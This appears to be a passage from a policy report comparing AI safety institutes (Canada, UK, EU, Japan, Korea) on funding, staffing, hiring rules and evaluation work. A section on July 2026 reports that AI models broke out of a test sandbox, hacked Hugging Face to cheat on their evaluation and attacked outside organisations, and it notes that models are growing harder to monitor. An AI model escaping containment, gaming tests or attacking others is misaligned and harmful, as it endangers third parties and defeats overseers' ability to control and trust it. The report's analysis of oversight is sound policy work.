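| June 2025 | Catalyst | 10 | C$100,000 for one year |
| November 2025 | Solution Network | 2 | C$700,000 over two years |
| February 2026 | Alignment | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second |
| March 2026 | Catalyst, second round | 8 | More than C$1 million in total |

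Catalyst grants fund risky ideas that could prove valuable. Each of the first ten supports up to two postdoctoral researchers, people who have recently finished a doctorate (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A team that hires two can spend at most C$50,000 on each, which would leave nothing for computing. The grant is enough only because a university already pays the professor and provides the laboratory.

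Solution Networks are larger teams that have to produce something people can use. One, a team of six, is building a free tool to help courts spot evidence made with AI (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). The other is writing the first safety and bias tests for Nigerian Pidgin, because models often mistake it for offensive language.

The alignment grants fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. They are part of an international scheme led by the UK institute, and Canada committed C$1 million to the scheme. CIFAR announced the call in early August 2025 and the four winners six and a half months later, on 19 February 2026. The quickest recruits from the AI Office's first call waited about as long.

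Two professors, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, direct the programme, and a council of experts advises CIFAR on it. CIFAR did not say in its announcements how it ranked the applications or how many it rejected.

The C$4.1 million is only 15% of CIFAR's C$27 million, although more than a quarter of the five years had passed. This does not necessarily mean that CIFAR is spending too slowly, because it also promotes work outside these grants, such as the Toronto-based Vector Institute's study of 11 leading models, and may have kept money for later rounds.

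### One project in detail

Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, has one of the alignment grants. According to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), she studies failures so rare that ordinary testing will never find them.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. A clean result is weak evidence of safety, because the tester could get one by luck even if the true failure rate *p* were fairly high. The chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still plausible after the test. After 1,000 clean conversations, that is 0.3%, or 300 times the real rate. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 clean conversations.

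Jiang wants to use statistical tools that other fields developed for rare events and that AI testers seldom use. One standard tool is importance sampling, in which testers choose conversations that are likely to go wrong, count the failures, and then give each failure less weight the rarer that kind of conversation is in real use. This works only if the testers can estimate how rare those conversations are. It is not known whether Jiang will use this method.

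A good method would help testers everywhere, including those at the AI Office, but someone still has to apply it to each new model, and Jiang's grant does not pay for that work.

### How many people the money could employ

There is no known public count of the institute's own staff or of its technical staff. CAISI's official web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, mentions "in-house expertise" but gives no number.

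The budget at least sets a rough upper limit on the number of staff. The table assumes that CIFAR's money covers the same five years as the whole budget, and that an employee costs C$200,000 a year, including pension, equipment and office space. The last column adds C$100,000 per person for computing.

| Part of the budget | Average per year | Staff at C$200,000 each | Staff at C$300,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
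| CIFAR | C$5.4 million | 27 | 18 |
| ISED office and NRC | C$4.6 million | 23 | 15 |
| Whole institute | C$10 million | 50 | 33 |

The office and the NRC together could therefore afford about 15 to 23 people. Some of them must handle policy, contracts and international relations, so the technical team is probably smaller. The main uncertainty is whether the NRC also pays some researchers from its own budget, which would allow a larger team.

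If Canada had put the whole C$50 million into one team, it could have employed 33 to 50 people, a similar number to the AI Office's safety unit. CIFAR reported that its programme involved more than 55 experts in 2025 alone, but most of them have other jobs and give the projects only part of their time, so the two figures are hardly comparable.

### Federal hiring rules

ISED fills its posts under the Public Service Employment Act, while the NRC, as a separate employer, runs its own recruitment. Collective agreements largely determine pay at both, so managers have little room to pay an exceptional engineer more. Computing staff and research scientists have different pay scales, and senior computing posts in the ministries pay very roughly C$100,000 to C$150,000 a year.

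Canada's citizenship rule is much looser than the AI Office's. When a ministry advertises a job to the public, qualified veterans come first, followed by citizens and, since 2021, permanent residents. An Indian engineer with permanent residence therefore competes on equal terms with most Canadians. A foreign specialist living abroad has a much poorer chance, because any qualified citizen or permanent resident comes first.

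All federal employees need at least a basic security check, called reliability status. Work with classified material requires a Secret or Top Secret clearance, which can take longer for people who have recently lived abroad. This could matter for tests of cyberattacks or weapons knowledge.

Each federal post also has its own language requirement. Some posts require only English, so a tester may not need French. Supervisors in Ottawa and Montréal generally have to be bilingual, so an engineer who speaks only English might be unable to lead the team, even if they do their own job well.

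ISED has its headquarters in Ottawa, while Canada's three national AI institutes are in Montréal (Mila), Toronto (the Vector Institute) and Edmonton (Amii). Montréal is about two hours from Ottawa by car, but a researcher from Toronto or Edmonton would probably have to move to work at ISED. Academics with a CIFAR grant can stay where they are.

Federal job cuts may make recruitment harder. In its November 2025 budget, the government planned to reduce the federal public service from a peak of about 368,000 people to about 330,000 by 2028–29. Employees who lose their jobs get priority for other vacancies they are qualified to fill, so managers have to consider them before hiring from outside, though few will have tested AI models. It is not publicly known whether the institute has lost any posts.

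### Are grants a good way to get testers?

The best argument for grants is that they attract excellent researchers. Each of the first ten Catalyst projects included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a leading AI researcher in a publicly funded position. One was Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He is unlikely to give up his university work for a civil-service job, but C$100,000 was enough to get a project from his group on explaining and monitoring what AI agents do.

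These academics are expensive if the government has to pay for more than a single project. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* that 42 new or renewed chairs would receive C$24 million, or about C$570,000 each. That money is separate from the institute's budget, so the institute benefits from researchers whom other programmes have already paid to keep in Canada. But some of them might have done similar research without the institute's grants.

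Grants also avoid the hiring rules. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists project members from Cornell University in the United States, from FAR.AI, which also works for the AI Office, and from the AI company Goodfire. None of them had to become a Canadian civil servant. The institute could later recruit the postdoctoral researchers if it has posts for them.

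A serious drawback is that the government has limited control over the topics. Mark Schaan, ISED's associate deputy minister, told senators in February 2026 that the institute focuses on risks such as deepfakes, cyber capabilities, malicious uses and alignment (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). CIFAR's projects cover deepfakes and alignment, but judging by CIFAR's descriptions, none of the 24 projects is testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. If the institute studies these dangers, it probably does so through the NRC.

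This is partly CIFAR's own choice, because it sets the theme of each call. All eight projects in the second Catalyst round draw on the social sciences or humanities, including studies of chatbots that imitate empathy in healthcare and of AI governance in Indigenous communities. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the programme would start with current and emerging risks and leave long-term threats to humanity's survival for later. da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, had already questioned whether the institute would prioritise the most serious risks of the next generation of AI. The alignment grants address some of that criticism by funding research on deceptive behaviour and loss of control.

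Academic research is also slow compared with the release of new models. An alignment project that applied in August 2025 and gets only one year of funding will finish in early 2027, and publishing the results may take longer. That is acceptable for a statistical method, which may stay useful for years, but far too slow if a minister needs to know by next week whether a new model is dangerous.

Speed matters less if developers won't give testers access to their models. Universities can test released models, as the Vector Institute did with 11, but they have no right to see unreleased ones. Companies may also hesitate to share secrets with academics whose careers depend on publishing. Employing testers directly would not be enough to solve this. Eight big developers promised in 2023 to let the UK institute check their models before release, but The Logic reported a year later that the institute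 had struggled to get access. The Canadian institute does have a cooperation agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

A 2026 case shows why the government still needs its own staff. On 10 February a woman killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned her from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations, but had not told the police. Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reported that in April the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said the institute had obtained all of OpenAI's safety protocols and was writing a report. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reported that later that month he said the institute was still working to get access.

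The review examined OpenAI's procedures and did not require running a model, but it needed people who could start at once, handle confidential documents and understand how a company detects dangerous users. A six-month grant competition could not have supplied them. The institute also lacked legal power, so it depended on OpenAI's cooperation even after eight deaths.

### Another C$50 million

In June 2026 the government promised to invest a further C$50 million in the institute. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets out three purposes for the money: tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". Testing was already part of the institute's role in 2024, so this is more a change of emphasis than a new mandate. The strategy gives the institute no power to demand models from companies.

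McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that the same strategy funds about 70 more research chairs. The chairs are for AI research in general, but they could increase the number of academics able to apply for CIFAR's safety grants.

The strategy does not specify how many years the new C$50 million covers or how much of it CIFAR will receive. Assuming it covers five years, the office and the NRC could afford another 15 to 23 people if the government divides it like the first C$50 million, or another 33 to 50 if they receive all of it.

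## What the staffing levels have allowed, compared with the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute has nearly three times as many technical staff as the EU AI Office's safety unit has staff in total. Transformer reported that the institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The institute's website now gives an undated figure of over 100 technical staff. Its total staff in 2026 is less certain. J-AISI put it at about 200 in March, but that is more likely an old or rounded figure than a sign that 50 people had left.

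| | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2023 | 2024 |
| All staff in 2025 | about 250 | more than 125 |
| Technical staff | about 90 in August 2025, over 100 since | No exact figure; 36 to about 40 people of all kinds in the safety unit |
| Funding | £100 million at the start (about €114 million) | €46.5 million |
| Who can apply for technical jobs | Nearly all nationalities, for many of the jobs | EU citizens |
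| Can it compel companies? | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

### Why the UK institute is larger

Funding explains the difference in total staff numbers fairly well. The UK institute started with about two and a half times the AI Office's funding and had about twice as many staff in 2025. The comparison is crude because the two amounts may cover different periods and both pay for more than salaries.

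Money doesn't explain the AI Office's mix of staff, or why it took 18 months to find a head for its safety unit and about two years to find a scientific adviser. The 27 technology specialists the Office recruited in 2024 equal about a fifth of its 2025 staff, while technical staff made up more than a third of the UK institute.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the UK institute in October, without saying how many years the money covers. The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which may compete with the institute for biologists.

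The citizenship rule excludes some candidates from the AI Office. But the EU has more than six times as many citizens as the UK, so the UK's advantage depends on how many foreigners it hires, and there is no known public breakdown of its staff by nationality. The rule also can't explain why at least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025, since both were already eligible to work in Brussels. Transformer, which found the moves in LinkedIn posts, did not report the reasons. They may have wanted better pay, more technical work or to live in London. At least one specialist, Friederike Grosse-Holz, moved from the UK institute to the AI Office.

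Autonomy is a better explanation for the speed of hiring. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that it could act like "great startups within government" because its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It can, for example, pay some specialists far more than others. Hogarth is praising his own organisation, but it did hire experienced people from AI companies within months. However, the government also gave the institute money and political backing at the same time, so simpler procedures may explain only part of the speed.

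Risto Uuk suggested another reason, which is that many of the UK institute's staff can concentrate entirely on advanced models because they are not part of a regulator. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the AI Office. This helps explain why a smaller share of its staff test models, but it makes the smaller total more puzzling, since a body with more duties should need more people. Uuk found it hard to understand why the Office was "much less ambitious". Being free of regulatory duties is also not enough to produce a large team. Japan's and Korea's institutes don't regulate either, and Japan's has about 30 staff while Korea's has six testers.

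Comparing the two bodies can't separate these explanations, because the UK institute differs from the AI Office on all of them. It also started earlier and recruits in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Any one of these advantages, or several together, could produce the gap. They depend on each other, since extra money does little for a manager who can't raise an offer. Better evidence would come from one body changing one rule. For example, if the AI Office opened a single technical search to non-EU citizens and kept the pay and procedure the same, the applications would show how much the citizenship rule matters.

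### What the two bodies have produced

The UK institute was far ahead of the EU AI Office in testing when Thurnherr and colleagues compared them in March 2025. It had evaluated 16 models, published a collection of benchmark tests, run a bounty programme and worked with the US institute to test a model before the model's release. The AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation. Its main achievement was the draft Code of Practice, which more than 1,000 participants had worked on under 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs.

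That comparison is now out of date, because the AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in an international exercise a few months later. But it is not known to have used its Article 92 power to evaluate a company's model. It has mainly used its power to demand information.

It began in the last week of August 2026, just over three weeks after it gained that power. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

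- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company that doesn't answer can expect another request and then a fine.

That is a lot of correspondence for two enforcement units with 71 people in total, and it suggests that the AI Office has enough staff to question many companies at once. It is harder to tell whether it has enough to check the answers, because it has not published any of its assessments.

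### The models that escaped in July 2026

The incidents that challenged both bodies began in July, when two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment during the company's own evaluation. Stan reported that the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

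OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. The Commission could not yet compel either company to provide anything, but both handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the AI Office had judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk said in November that the Commission had also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

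Stanciuc reported that in early December, more than four months after the Hugging Face hack, the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations.

The UK had a much larger team of testers than the EU but less legal leverage. In a letter of 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what companies have to report after incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, so the EU was ahead of the UK on this point despite its smaller team.

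### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The main obstacle to a case against OpenAI or Anthropic may be legal. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act covers the two incidents, both of which happened during tests.

But Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. On that reading, a company can break the law by failing to foresee that a model might escape during testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned investigations similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

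The two articles are difficult to reconcile. The word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect if Article 2 always took precedence, but the exclusion would mean little for the most advanced models if Article 55 always did. A court may have to decide. The facts could also differ between the companies, and the exclusion would be harder to apply to any model already on the market when it escaped.

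More testers could help establish the facts, though they would not resolve this question. To show that a company's risk assessment was inadequate, the AI Office needs people who can judge whether a competent developer would have foreseen the escape. They would have to examine how the company sealed off the test environment, what the logs recorded and how quickly anyone noticed the escape.

### What Japan, Korea and Canada have published

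J-AISI has published many guides and very few test results. In its status report for 2025, it lists:

- guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming them
- a free evaluation tool with test data
- a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems
- a framework for responding to incidents
- a manual for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer

Apart from the international tests, the list contains no evaluation of a particular company's model. J-AISI signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 but reports no tests resulting from the agreement. It lists developing its own evaluation capability as a future task. Focusing on guides is sensible for such a small secretariat, because one guide can help hundreds of companies while an evaluation covers one model. But it means the Japanese government can't yet rely on J-AISI for a quick judgement on a new model.

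Little is public about what Korea's six testers have found. The institute did work on a safety evaluation of a model from Kakao, a Korean internet company, and the science ministry published that evaluation in December 2025.

Canada's published work comes mainly from outsiders, such as the Vector Institute and the university teams that CIFAR funds.

### The joint tests

The international network of institutes has run three joint tests, which show what the smaller members can do when others share the work. J-AISI dates the reports on the second and third tests to mid-2025.

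| Test | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on answers about a given text and in several languages | Small differences in method can change a score |
| February to June 2025 | Singapore led a test of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages and on five kinds of harm | Safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English |
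| July 2025 | Singapore led tests of whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud, and the UK led tests of their hacking ability | Results depend heavily on the set-up, and automated grading needs human checks |

Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the UK took part in the second and third tests. The members divided the work by language, which is a good use of small teams. A Japanese tester can judge whether an answer in Japanese is harmful, so no other member has to hire someone to do it.

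The last test was mainly about method, partly because agents are sensitive to settings that barely matter for a chatbot. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will usually report a failure. If another allows ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The two institutes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agent, even though both tested it correctly. Agreeing on such settings helps institutes prepare for real evaluations, but it gives a government little information about whether a new model is dangerous.

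Taking part in the tests is also weak evidence of a body's own capacity, because the UK and Singapore designed most of them and not every member is recorded as having run a model. Members that ran one in the agent test, such as the AI Office, France and Korea, had at least a few people who could carry out a difficult evaluation that someone else had designed.

### What more staff could fix

Some of these shortcomings would remain even if every institute were as large as the UK's.

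| Shortcoming | Would more testers help? | Would a change in the law help? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office could not compel OpenAI or Anthropic in July 2026 | No | The power came into force on 2 August |
| The AI Act may not cover escapes during testing | Only with the evidence | Yes, or a court ruling |
| The AI Office has no known Article 92 evaluation | Possibly | No, it already has the power |
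| J-AISI lists no evaluation of its own of a company's model | Yes | Only for unreleased models |
| The UK institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release | No | Yes |

The last case is the clearest evidence that staff alone are not enough. The UK institute had over 100 technical staff and years of experience with Anthropic's models, but *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that the company gave it no access to Mythos 5.1 before the release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Under a voluntary system, a company can therefore change how open it is within a week, and the institute has little say.

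The lack of an Article 92 evaluation is the hardest gap to explain. The AI Office may not have enough staff to run one. The Act also lets it test a model for compliance only when the company's information is insufficient, and the Office was still reading the replies in December. But it could test a model to investigate a systemic risk without waiting for the replies, so the law doesn't fully explain the delay. If the Office finds the replies inadequate and still doesn't test any models in 2027, a lack of staff will be a much more convincing explanation.

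Virkkunen and Voss disagree less than they seem to. In October, Virkkunen said that "we in Europe are well equipped" for the safety of very capable models, because the AI Act covers their whole life cycle (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)). Voss objects that too few people enforce the Act and wants at least 200 in the two units responsible. Both could be right, since Virkkunen is mostly defending the rules themselves. Her claim is more doubtful for now, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the whole life cycle. The units are far smaller than Voss asked for, but he has not shown that 200 people would have handled the summer's incidents any faster.

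Even a large institute can't yet establish that a very capable model is safe. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November the UK institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

### How many testers does a regulator need?

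A regulator that can require companies to provide evidence should need fewer testers than an institute that can't, because it can check the companies' tests instead of repeating them all. Medicines regulators similarly check the data from trials that drug companies run.

Someone still has to check the results that companies report, and checking a few at random can easily miss serious errors. Suppose a company reports 40 test results for a new model and two are seriously wrong. If the AI Office redoes five tests chosen at random, it has a 24% chance of finding at least one of the errors. To raise that chance to 76%, it would have to redo 20.

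A small team can be more effective than this. A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover may deter a company from falsifying a result even if the chance of discovery is only 24%, although it won't prevent honest mistakes. Testers who have run many evaluations also don't choose at random, because they know which results are most likely to be wrong, and they can often find the problem in the logs without repeating the test. The argument for a small team therefore holds only if its members are unusually good, and the AI Office finds such people the hardest to recruit.

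Martino Lena thinks that extra evaluators would not be enough, because they would still grade models against the companies' own standards. Her best example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. Suppose a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 75% if refusals count as successes, 55% if they count as failures and 69% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but another company could choose differently and report a lower score for an equally capable model.

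She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which companies make such choices and require them to explain each one. That would make the companies' reports easier to compare and save the Office's testers some investigation. The Office would still need testers to notice when an explanation doesn't match what the company did, and to decide whether the choice matters for that model.

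The AI Office is now considering a method that would need more evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena. Placing two evaluators at each of five companies would take ten people, more than a quarter of the AI Safety unit's staff in July.

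If independent organisations do the work instead, the AI Office will need fewer staff but will have to decide which organisations to trust. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop the Office held on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The questions for the January workshop include whether a regulator should grade evaluators and whether evaluators should have to wait before moving between jobs. Both measures would protect the quality of evaluations, but a waiting period would also shrink the small group of people who can do them.
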